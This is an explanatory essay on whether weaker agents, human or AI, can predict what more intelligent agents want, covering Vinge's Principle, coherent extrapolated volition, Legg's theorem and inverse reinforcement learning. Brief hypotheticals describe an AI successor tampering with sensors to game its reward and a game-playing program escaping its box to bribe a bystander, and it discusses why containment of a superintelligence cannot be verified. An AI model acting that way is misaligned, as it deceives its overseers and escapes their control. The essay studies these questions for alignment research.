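# Can a less intelligent agent predict what a more intelligent one would want?

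## The question and the cases in which it arises

Several proposals in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, depend on one agent predicting what a more intelligent agent would want. The more intelligent agent may be a human with better knowledge and judgement than anyone now has, or a machine that another machine is about to build. According to an old argument, such prediction is impossible, because anyone who could reach a more intelligent agent's conclusions would already be as intelligent.

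In 1966 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge published a story whose hero, according to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, is a chimpanzee with intelligence surgically raised to the human level. Vinge thought the important sequel would be about the first human being to undergo such an enhancement, but he never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and he recalled that the reply from his editor, John Campbell, began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that every writer who imagines a greater intelligence faces the same problem. He could write about an ape with human-level intelligence because he knew from the inside what a human mind is like, but an enhanced human would have to think better than he did. Alignment researchers have since named a general claim after him. Vinge's Principle states that in domains too complex for perfect play, a less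 intelligent agent cannot predict the exact choices of a more intelligent one.

Campbell was talking about fiction, where a novelist has to supply a character's thoughts and actions. Predicting only what the character wants is a different task. It might be easier, since a spectator who could never find a chess champion's moves still knows that the champion wants to win. It might also be harder, if greater intelligence changes what an agent wants as well as how it pursues it.

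Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals across many domains. The *predictor* is the less capable agent, human or machine, that tries to work out what another agent wants or would want. The *stronger agent* is the more capable one whose wishes are being predicted, and it may be existing, planned, or hypothetical. These terms are relative, so the same agent can fill both roles. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, is the stronger agent when people try to predict what it would want, and the predictor when it tries to do the same for a still more capable machine. Any real limit on people's ability to predict the first machine's wishes would also apply to the first machine when it tries to predict the second's.

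### Kinds of preference

"What somebody wants" can mean several things, some harder to predict than others. A man who buys a train ticket to visit his mother wants the ticket only as a means, which is an *instrumental preference*. He wants his mother's company for its own sake, which is a *final preference*. On the journey he thinks about his brother, who is ill and whom he likes much less. He asks himself whether liking should decide whom he visits, concludes that need matters more, and now wants to see his brother too. This is a *reflective preference*, because he reached it by reasoning about what to value.

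A reflective preference can also be final or instrumental. "Reflective" describes how the man came to hold a preference, while the other two labels describe the role it plays, so his wish to see his brother may be both reflective and final. The distinction matters for prediction. A predictor who has a timetable and knows where the man's mother lives can work out which ticket he will want, and can infer his fondness for her from years of visits. But the wish to see his brother did not exist until he had thought the matter through. To foresee it, a predictor would have had to guess which considerations would strike him and how much weight he would give them.

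### Fred and the boxes

Alignment often concerns preferences that nobody yet holds. An *extrapolated preference* is what a person or agent would want after stated improvements, such as knowing more or thinking better. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea through a man called Fred, who knows that one of two boxes holds a diamond. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but his helper knows that the diamond is in box B.

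Handing over box A would do what Fred asked but would not get him what he wanted. Yudkowsky explains why in several ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box, and will predictably wish he had chosen the other one. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and A was only his guess about which box that was. If he had known the diamond was in box B, he would have picked B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of A Fred's decision, and uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants B.

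Every description gives the same answer in this example because only an instrumental preference has to change. Fred's final preference, for the diamond, stays the same. The helper already has the one fact needed to make the correction. The improved Fred, who knows what is in the boxes, is no more intelligent than the helper and knows nothing that the helper does not. People make extrapolations like this so often that they rarely notice them. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that turns out to hold only lemonade. Someone who brings the lemonade is acting on what the friend would want if they could see into the refrigerator.

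Yudkowsky then asks Fred what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence. No single fact would help him, because he would have to learn whole disciplines, acquire new skills, answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. Even if he took a crash course and it went well, he would need years before he could write anything. Yudkowsky expects that Freds whose lives took different turns during those years would probably write different AIs. He also asks whether the Fred of today would recognise any of these later Freds, who would have rejected so many of his people's beliefs.

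To answer the diamond question, the helper needs only one fact that the improved Fred would know, and can learn it by looking in the boxes. The question about code is harder because the improved Fred knows and understands things that the helper may not. The helper has to guess at reflective preferences that Fred will form only after a long education, if he ever forms them. The two questions lie at opposite ends of a range, and success on questions like the first is weak evidence of success on questions like the second. The helper can still predict something about the harder cases. Yudkowsky points out that Fred, who doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, still wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips.

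An extrapolation might make other improvements besides adding information. The Arbital entry includes considering more arguments and gaining self-knowledge. Somebody bent on revenge against a rival family could give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies over time. A campaigner who believes that he wants green shoes banned out of kindness might drop the cause on seeing how much of his motive is bitterness towards the people who wear them. Philosophers worked with similar ideas well before anyone applied them to machines. Arbital lists the ideal-advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among the most closely related ideas, along with the reflective equilibrium of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman. Ideal-advisor theories tie what is good for a person to what a better-informed version of that person would want. In reflective equilibrium, people adjust principles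 and particular judgements to each other until they fit.

Only some of the things that can change what a person wants count as improvements. A pill might make somebody want to commit murder, and a sufficiently clever visual pattern might, in Arbital's example, hack a brain into accepting anything. Neither would reveal what the person "would want" in the relevant sense. So a predictor needs both a forecast of how a mind would change and some account of which changes the person would accept as learning and which as damage. The person could revise that account after thinking longer.

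### Three cases

The question comes up in alignment in at least three forms, which differ in who is predicting and what information the predictor has.

In the first case, people ask an AI to do what improved humans would want. The best-known proposal is *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 suggestion that an AI do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster, where those wishes agree. The AI is the predictor, and the agent it predicts is a hypothetical, improved humanity. Yudkowsky notes that people's volition can't be observed directly, so the AI would have to construct it from a model of their minds and whatever else it knows. Whether the improved humans are more intelligent than the AI depends on how far the improvement goes. An AI already more intelligent than any living person would have no trouble predicting humans who had only learned a few more facts,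 but it could be the less intelligent party if the extrapolation took those humans past its own level. The people deciding whether to switch on such a system face the same question if they want any idea in advance of what it will conclude, and they are less able to answer it than the AI is.

In the second case, an AI designs its *successor*, a more capable agent that it builds or becomes by changing itself. The designer has a stake in what the new agent will want, because once the new agent is running, its wishes will shape events more than the designer's do. This is no longer a remote prospect. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post by Anthropic, introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that, by the company's figures, its model Claude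 "led" 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, an AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured.

In the third case the stronger agent already exists, and a weaker one serves it or gives it instructions. A small AI model that does tasks for a larger one has to guess what the larger one wants when its instructions don't cover a situation. People who instruct a superhuman system face a similar difficulty, since they must predict how it will interpret their words. They must also ask whether they will keep wanting what they asked for. In an example on Arbital, the ancient Greeks have a superintelligence at their disposal. They would have told it to promote the personal virtues, including, say, a glorious death in battle, and a machine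 that obeyed them perfectly would have fixed that ideal in place for all their descendants. Yudkowsky advises anyone who finds a genie in a bottle to lock it away unless it attends to its owner's volition as well as the owner's decision.

The predictor has the most evidence in the third case and the least in the first. It can question an existing agent and watch how that agent behaves. It can do neither with a successor that nobody has built yet, although the successor's designer can study the plans and test early versions. The improved humans of CEV may never exist, in which case no event will show that a prediction about them was wrong. Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. In his view, if the friend, Fred, says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the matter is settled.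 This check works because Fred is there to object and understands what he is objecting to. It gives much less guidance when present-day Fred could not understand the extrapolated wish.

### Two meanings of "what a successor would want"

In the second case, "what a successor would want" is ambiguous. It can mean the goals the successor will have once it runs, or the goals the designer would want the successor to pursue if the designer had thought about the matter better. The two meanings require different predictions, based on different evidence.

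Suppose a city puts an AI in charge of traffic, with the goal of short journey times, and the AI sets out to design a more capable replacement. It needs to know what the replacement will aim at, because a flaw in training might make the replacement aim at short *recorded* times and learn to tamper with the sensors. The AI would investigate this by examining the replacement's code, training and behaviour under test. A separate question is whether short journey times were the right target. With more thought, the AI might conclude that pedestrians' time counts as much as drivers', or that speed matters only because of what people travel for. The evidence on this second question lies in the AI's own preferences, what the city wanted from it, and the arguments that would change its mind, so inspecting the replacement will not settle it.

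A designer can get either one right and the other wrong. The Greeks predicted their machine's preferences correctly, because it has exactly the goals they gave it, but they were wrong about what they would have wanted after further reflection. Another designer might know what it would conclude after another century of thought, but build a machine that wants something else. In Arbital's account, a machine devoted to making paperclips doesn't disagree with anyone about what is right, and moral argument doesn't change what it does. By the same reasoning, a designer that correctly predicts its successor will want paperclips learns nothing from this about whether to want them too.

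Extrapolated humans raise the same problem. After twenty years of studying mathematics, Fred might want a library for himself but still want his earlier self, standing in front of the boxes, to have the diamond. Anyone trying to help the present Fred by predicting what a wiser Fred would want has to decide which of these two wishes to predict.

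## The argument that a weaker agent cannot predict a stronger one

The standard form of the argument uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* has it, anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Spelled out for a club player called Ann, the reasoning runs as follows:

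1. Deep Blue plays better chess than Ann.
2. Suppose that Ann could predict, in every position, exactly which move Deep Blue would make.
3. Then in a game of her own she could make that move whenever her turn came.
4. A player who always makes Deep Blue's move plays as well as Deep Blue.
5. So Ann would play as well as Deep Blue. She doesn't, and therefore she cannot predict its every move.

This argument is valid, and it needs no theory of intelligence beyond a measure of playing strength. But it shows only that Ann cannot predict every move without help. She might foresee most of Deep Blue's moves, such as the recapture of a queen or the only legal escape from a check, and still lose because of the few she missed. With a second copy of Deep Blue she could predict every move, but then she and the copy would together play as well as the original.

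Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extends the argument from chess to every domain. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. The step from equal decisions to equal intelligence is weaker here than in chess, where anybody can move the pieces, because carrying out a decision can take skill that predicting it doesn't. For example, a person who could predict a surgeon's every incision still couldn't operate. Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can predict such a system "precisely and consistently", and he allows that statistical forecasts may do better than chance.

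### Simple games and slow calculation

In tic-tac-toe, a human who knows the basic strategies already plays perfectly, so no opponent can do better than draw. A more intelligent player would have no advantage like Deep Blue's over Ann, which is why Vinge's Principle applies only to domains too complex for perfect play. This exception may be small, because a computer playing a simple game is still part of a complex world. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines a tic-tac-toe program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, reaches the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

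A reader of the Arbital page raised another objection, which is that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and so predict its moves exactly. This is true, given enough time. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million possible moves a second, according to *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov's 2010 essay in the New York Review of Books. Someone who evaluated one a second by hand would need over six years to reproduce a single second of the search, and more than eleven hundred years to reproduce three minutes of it. That person would also beat Kasparov, in a game without a clock. So the argument establishes a limit on prediction within some budget of time and computing power. It doesn't show that any step in Deep Blue's calculation is beyond Ann's understanding. (A stronger agent might also think in concepts that the predictor lacks, but that is a separate difficulty, and chess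 doesn't raise it.)

Yudkowsky points out that an agent can be hard to predict without being stronger if it searches among options that humans tend to overlook, so a surprising move is weak evidence that an agent is stronger.

### Vingean uncertainty

The discussion so far concerns exact actions, which a predictor often doesn't need to know. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city that the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict each turn, but can predict before the trip starts that it will end at the airport. To make that prediction, the visitor needs to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough to do it, and knows the roads. *Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure of a smarter agent's next action while being confident of the outcome it will bring about.

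Expecting an outcome without being able to predict the steps is odder than the airport example suggests. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart, so he can only predict either man's next move by guessing the best one. In any given position, he would predict the same move for both, yet he still expects Kasparov to win. Since the moves alone decide the game, it is fair to ask where that expectation comes from.

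Early chess programs had habits, such as moving the queen too often, that helped observers predict their moves. Yudkowsky argues that these habits disappeared as programs improved, in remarks on the Go program AlphaGo that the Future of Life Institute published in 2016. A human master's forecast of a modern program's move should now match the master's own estimate of which move is best.

Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises*, another post from 2008, introduced a hypothetical chess player that draws each move at random from Yudkowsky's own probabilities for Kasparov's move. A later version, RandomBlue, is based on Deep Blue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, Ann writes down a probability for every legal move, and RandomBlue draws its move from her list. Ann therefore has exactly the same expectations about each player's next move.

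Suppose that on each of 40 turns Ann assigns a total probability of 10% to moves that lose the game. RandomBlue then has a 90% chance of avoiding a losing move on each turn, but only a 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, chance of avoiding one on all 40, so it has about a 98.5% chance of playing at least one. Ann expects hardly any losing moves from Deep Blue, even though she assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves on every turn.

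This is consistent because Ann doesn't know which moves are the losing ones. If two moves look equally good to her but one, unknown to her, loses, she gives each a 50% chance of being Deep Blue's move. She is also nearly sure that Deep Blue will find the sound one, while RandomBlue will pick the losing one half the time. A commenter on the 2008 post objected that a player who chose moves according to someone's probabilities for Kasparov would never make a terrible move, because anyone sure that Kasparov wouldn't play it would give it zero probability. That is true of blunders the predictor can recognise, but RandomBlue loses through the ones Ann can't recognise, so it improves as she does. If she put only 1% on losing moves at each turn, RandomBlue would still play at least one in about a third of its games.

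Ann also interprets surprising moves from the two players differently. If RandomBlue makes a move that she thought was poor, she attributes it to bad luck and expects the game to end sooner, but if Deep Blue makes the same move, she concludes that she missed something in the position. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same account of Stockfish 17, a recent chess engine. The rules of chess determine every consequence of every move, but no human player can trace them all, so a weaker player learns something about chess from a stronger player's unexpected move.

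Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* asked whether this was anything special, since a pinball's path is also hard to predict, yet everybody knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader replied that anyone who had the odds of each bounce could use them to calculate where the ball would finish. If Ann did the same with her odds for each of Deep Blue's moves, she would wrongly expect RandomBlue's results. To predict the outcome correctly, she also has to know that Deep Blue is trying to win.

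Under Vingean uncertainty, a predictor is confident about the outcome because she knows the agent's goal and believes the agent can reach it against whatever opposition it meets. Ann would have no idea who would win a game between two copies of Deep Blue. She can use a known goal to predict a result, but she can't use this method to find out what an agent wants. If she doesn't know the goal, she still becomes less certain about the agent's actions as it gets more intelligent, but she no longer becomes more confident about the outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Vingean uncertainty to explain why people find it hard to describe concretely what a misaligned AI would do.

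### From actions to preferences

The Deep Blue argument depends on Ann being able to copy the moves she predicts, which would make her as strong a player as Deep Blue. It applies to preferences as well only if predicting a stronger agent's preferences would also give the predictor that agent's ability.

The argument does not apply to a final preference that is known and fixed. Ann knows that Deep Blue is trying to win, though knowing this does not make her better at chess. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves once they had built it to beat them, but they still knew it was trying to win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on this distinction in a reply to Vinge, which Yampolskiy reproduces. Bostrom argued that superintelligences will have the technology to make the world conform to their values, and that people will be in a position to influence those values. A list of the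 values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence arrives would therefore yield a short list of the ways the world might turn out.

Bostrom's forecast depends on the machine's values staying fixed. If the machine later reconsidered them, the list would describe only its initial values. Whether a capable agent would preserve its final preferences as it changed itself is a separate problem, which belongs with the question of how an agent can trust its successor.

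A weaker agent can predict some of a stronger agent's instrumental preferences but not others. At a given point in a game, Deep Blue's search may favour getting a knight to a certain square. A complete list of such preferences, down to the next move, would be a list of Deep Blue's moves, which Ann can't predict. Yudkowsky gives an example from outside chess. People in the eleventh century would have understood wanting a cool house, and might have thought of running river water over its surfaces. But they wouldn't have seen why anybody would want an air conditioner, even if shown a sketch of one, because they didn't know the facts that make it work.

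Broader instrumental preferences are easier to foresee. Yampolskiy holds that an agent's final goals can be almost anything, but that sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. He quotes an Arbital discussion in which people find a huge alien machine containing superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. So a predictor may know that a stronger agent will want energy, but not what it will build to get it.

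The Deep Blue argument does apply to reflective preferences. The man on the train, for example, asked himself whether liking or need should decide whom he visits. If a predictor could foresee every answer a stronger agent would reach to questions like this, it could adopt those answers and hold views as good as the stronger agent's without doing the reasoning. So if the stronger agent is better at thinking about what to value, the predictor cannot foresee all of its answers.

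Ann's confidence that Deep Blue will win also depends on the rules of chess, which define winning before the game begins. An agent reflecting on what to value is still working out its goal. A predictor may be quite sure that the agent will reason well without knowing whether it will decide in favor of liking or need.

This doesn't show that reflective preferences are unpredictable. A student who can't prove a conjecture may have seen it hold in every case she tried, and so be right to expect that her professor will prove it. Similarly, Fred's helper could rule out a solar system full of paperclips without predicting what code Fred would write. The copying argument shows only that the weaker agent can't predict every preference correctly, and it could still get most of them right. Its errors are likely to be on questions where the considerations are closely balanced, or where it hasn't thought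 of the deciding one. Unfortunately, these are also the questions on which people would most want to know what a wiser mind would conclude.

### The limit for a superintelligence

The same five steps would apply if Ann were a superintelligence and Deep Blue were her more capable successor. Arbital concludes that any agent that builds another or rewrites its own code must approve the new design without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive, think or do. Only a logically omniscient agent, one that already knows every consequence of what it knows, would be an exception. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that for such an agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally amounts to knowing exactly how that self will act. A superintelligence would know far more consequences than people do, but its time and memory would still be finite, so it would not be logically omniscient.

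An AI designing its successor might still be better placed than a human, because it would have the successor's design. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who point out that a designer may be able to predict the consequences of running an agent by inspecting its design, or to choose among consequences by choosing among designs. Choosing can be much easier than predicting. An architect, for example, decides whether a house will have stairs and so doesn't have to predict it. But Deep Blue's programmers had all of its code and still didn't know what moves it would make. A designer could likewise know exactly how its successor will reason about values without knowing what it will conclude. If the successor gets its goals from training, as current AI systems largely do, the designer may not even know what goals that reasoning starts from.

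A superintelligence might also be better at abstract reasoning about minds. People can predict that a gas will fill a room without following a single molecule. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes that nobody can predict in full detail without working through every step, some of which are predictable at a coarser level. Reflection on values may also be predictable at a coarser level, and a more capable reasoner would have a better chance of finding that level. Alternatively, such reflection might resemble tic-tac-toe, where further intelligence makes no difference to the result beyond a certain point. If there is such a point, which nobody has shown, an agent past it could predict its successor's conclusions by working them out for itself.

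Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a predictor's surprise will be proportional to the difference in intelligence between the two agents. He offers no measurements to support this, but if something like it holds, a superintelligence that built a slightly more intelligent successor would be far less surprised by it than humans would be by either of them.

### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved a stricter result in which both parties are computer programs. He considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the symbols so far and guesses the next one. It *learns to predict* a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, so it cannot fail for lack of computing power.

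For any predictor p, he constructs a sequence on which p is always wrong:

1. Run p before it has seen anything, and write down the opposite of its guess as the first symbol, so that x₁ = 1 − p(nothing).
2. Show p this symbol, and write down the opposite of its next guess, so that x₂ = 1 − p(x₁).
3. Show p both symbols and do the same again, so that x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and continue in this way for ever.

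Mathematicians call this a diagonal construction. For a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat, it gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A child could continue that sequence, but this predictor gets every symbol wrong.

The complexity K of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is defined in a corresponding way. A program can generate the sequence that defeats p by running a copy of p and reversing each guess, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have complexity greater than n. Therefore K(p) > n − c, which means that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. Legg also shows that a predictor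 only slightly more complex than n is enough, so the bound is nearly exact.

This resembles Vinge's Principle, with complexity in place of intelligence, but complexity and intelligence do not always go together. Legg proves that very simple predictors can learn some enormously complex sequences. For example, if a sequence opens with a long patternless string and then continues with zeros forever, a program that always guesses 0 will predict every term after the opening. He also shows that every sequence some program can generate has a predictor hardly more complex than the sequence. The theorem rules out a simple predictor that succeeds with everything, but a given simple predictor may still succeed with a given complex agent, depending on what that agent does.

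One short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. The predictor runs all programs of up to n symbols for 2^(n+1) steps each, and uses the first one that fits what it has seen to predict the next symbol. This is infeasible in practice by the hundredth symbol. But it shows that when predictors have unlimited time, only sequences that are extraordinarily slow to compute are hard to predict, and no real agent acts that slowly.

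The difficulty returns when computing time is limited. Reversing a guess takes almost no computation, so, as Legg notes, the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count computing time. An agent with enough time to run the predictor and then do the opposite will defeat it. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) applies the same construction to programs that answer yes or no within a time limit. He shows that any general method for working out what such programs will decide must sometimes take longer than the programs themselves. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) reports Lloyd's conclusion that people cannot know their decisions in advance without effectively simulating the whole process of reaching them.

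This is the closest thing to a proof that predicting a reflective preference requires doing the reasoning behind it. But it applies only to general methods of prediction, and only to some decisions, since many people know in the morning what they will order at dinner.

The decisions for which the proof guarantees failure are also unusual, because they come from agents built to contradict the prediction. Philosophers argued over a human version in the 1960s. Michael Scriven described a person who wants to avoid being predicted, works out what the predictor will say, and then does something else. *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, a 1966 reply by Lewis and Richardson, lists what this person needs, including enough computing speed and memory to finish the calculation before the deadline, and argues that Scriven's assumptions about computation contradict one another. Whichever side is right,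 an improved Fred would have no motive to falsify his helper's forecast, and an AI's successor would have one only if it was working against its designer. For an agent with no such motive, the diagonal argument gives no reason to expect failure in any particular case.

The construction also works against predictors that output probabilities. The hostile sequence can always continue with whichever symbol the predictor assigns a lower probability, and Legg shows that the predictor then does no better than a coin toss. Some predictors can learn all sequences up to a given level of complexity, but he also proves that, above some level, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor does so. He puts this threshold at a complexity of around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine. A designer who wanted a fully general predictor of other agents would have to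 rely on one without a proof that it works.

### Undecidability

A related set of results comes from the *halting problem*, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for all programs and inputs. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) uses this result to argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will stay contained.

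The proof assumes a perfect harm-checker, a procedure that takes any program and input and correctly reports whether running the program would harm humans. Someone could then write a program that runs another program T on an input I and, if T stops, does something harmful. This program causes harm only if T stops, so the harm-checker would reveal whether T stops, for any T and any I. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm-checker.

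The same argument applies to many properties besides harm. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a proof with the same structure. It constructs a program that shows the property only if some other program halts, so a test for the property would also be a test for halting. If "wants what its designer wants" is a property of a program's behaviour, then no procedure can detect it correctly in every possible program.

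Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem in support of unpredictability, but it has little to do with differences in intelligence. A superintelligence can't solve the halting problem either, and the programs that a checker gets wrong need not be intelligent. These results apply to a procedure that has to be right about all programs, whereas a designer usually wants to know about one. The answer for a single program may be easy to establish. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will clearly stop. A cautious designer could also use a checker that returns "don't know" whenever it can't establish the answer, and refuse to run any successor that gets that result. The designer would reject some harmless successors, but the checker would never wrongly pass a harmful one.

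Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers prove software correct in restricted classes, such as train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligence would fall outside any such class because it could simulate arbitrary programs and would take the state of the world as its input. That makes verifying a superintelligence difficult, very likely beyond present methods, but not impossible in the sense of the theorem. Even if an agent is able to run any program, its designers can restrict which ones it will run. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose something similar in response to the theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, so they propose that designers build alignment into the architecture from the start and guarantee that the system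 always halts.

### Beliefs about computations that nobody has run

The results so far are about what no predictor can do. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) study what a limited reasoner can achieve when it has to judge the result of a calculation before it can carry it out.

They distinguish two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. An observer might not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss that the observer didn't see. Or the observer might know everything about the machine but not have had time to work out what it does. For example, if it computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd, the observer can find the answer by calculation, without any new observation. This second kind is *logical uncertainty*, and it is the kind Ann has when she looks at a chess position.

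Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts that a reasoner hasn't yet worked out. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as confident of a consequence as of whatever implies it. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

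Garrabrant and colleagues replace this demand with a weaker one, which they explain in terms of a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Meanwhile, a slow process produces proofs one at a time. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits from its prices. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes how this works before all the proofs are available. If somebody has proved that two statements can't both be true, one share in each will pay at most a dollar in total, even though neither statement has been settled. If the reasoner priced the two shares at 80 cents each, traders could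 profit by selling it both for $1.60.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets this condition, and derive its other good properties from the condition alone. If a program's outputs always stay within a certain range, the algorithm learns to predict that they will, often long before it could compute them. If it has no efficient way to guess distant digits of π, it learns to give each about a 10% chance of being a 7. Its beliefs also become consistent with one another in the limit, and it learns to treat its later beliefs as more reliable than its present ones.

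This means that an agent can have reasonable beliefs about the result of a computation it can't run. An AI that can't follow a stronger successor's reasoning to the end could still learn patterns in the successor's conclusions and assign sensible probabilities to the next one. This doesn't conflict with Legg, because a logical inductor does no better than other predictors on a sequence built to defeat it.

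Two things limit how much a predictor gains from this. First, Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "ultimately impractical". They say that it uses its resources inefficiently and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Second, well-calibrated beliefs may contain very little information. Calibration means that, of the things a reasoner considers 30% likely, about 30% turn out to be true. In a position with 20 legal moves, Ann can be calibrated by giving each move a 5% probability, which does not help her in a game.

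To do better than that, a predictor needs to find patterns in cases whose results it can eventually check. The digits of π provide an endless supply of such cases, and so do chess engines, which have left records of a great many games. So far there are no such cases for what a wiser humanity would conclude about what to value. A designer building its first successor can learn only from its own changes of mind and those of any early versions it has tested.

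## Inferring a stronger agent's preferences from its behaviour

Ann can expect Deep Blue to win because she already knows that it is trying to. When nobody knows what a stronger agent wants, a predictor has to work it out from what the agent does. The standard method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts with an agent's behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it. A reward function scores each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies this function and a machine searches for behaviour that earns a high total score.

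Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build machines that could learn a task by watching an expert. They noted that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a list of what the agent does in each situation. It can also apply to situations that aren't on the list. Engineers have used rewards inferred from demonstrations to guide self-driving cars through surroundings where nobody had recorded any driving.

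A common version of the method has four steps:

1. Record the situations the agent faced and what it chose in each.
2. Assume a model of how the agent gets from its goal to its choices.
3. For each goal the agent might have, calculate how probable the recorded choices would be under that model.
4. Favour the goals that make the choices probable, after allowing for how plausible each goal was to begin with.

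The second step needs an assumption from outside the data. Most algorithms assume that the agent chooses perfectly, or perfectly apart from some random noise, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The usual model of noisy choice is *Boltzmann rationality*:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here P(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more often.

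The formula describes the agent's choices, so Q ought to be the agent's own estimate of how well each action will turn out. But the observer can't see that estimate, so she has to use her own. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) explicitly assumes that the agent and the observer share a model of their surroundings. Using her own estimate does little harm when the observer is a robot learning a simple task, because it can often calculate the best plan for every candidate goal. But an observer's values of Q will be wrong in exactly the cases where the agent judges consequences better than she does.

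### The queen sacrifice

Suppose Ann is watching a strong chess player whose goal she doesn't know. The player can sacrifice its queen or make a safe move. Ann looks a few moves ahead and estimates the player's chance of winning at 0.1 after the sacrifice and 0.5 after the safe move. She considers two possible goals, winning and losing, and takes Q to be the chance of achieving the goal. If there are no draws, Q for a player who wants to lose is 0.9 for the sacrifice and 0.5 for the safe move.

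With β = 5, the formula gives these probabilities:

| The player's goal | Sacrifices the queen | Plays the safe move |
|---|---|---|
| To win | 12% | 88% |
| To lose | 88% | 12% |

The sacrifice is therefore about 7.4 (e²) times more likely if the player wants to lose. Ann began with odds of 99 to 1 that it wanted to win, because nearly all chess players do. One sacrifice reduces the odds to about 13 to 1, and a second to less than 2 to 1. After a third, in another game, the odds are about 4 to 1 that the player wants to lose.

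Ben, who sees further than Ann, notices that the sacrifice leads to a strong attack and rates it at 0.9. He uses the same formula, β and starting odds. For him, each sacrifice is 7.4 times more likely if the player wants to *win*, and after three sacrifices he puts the odds that it does at about 40,000 to 1.

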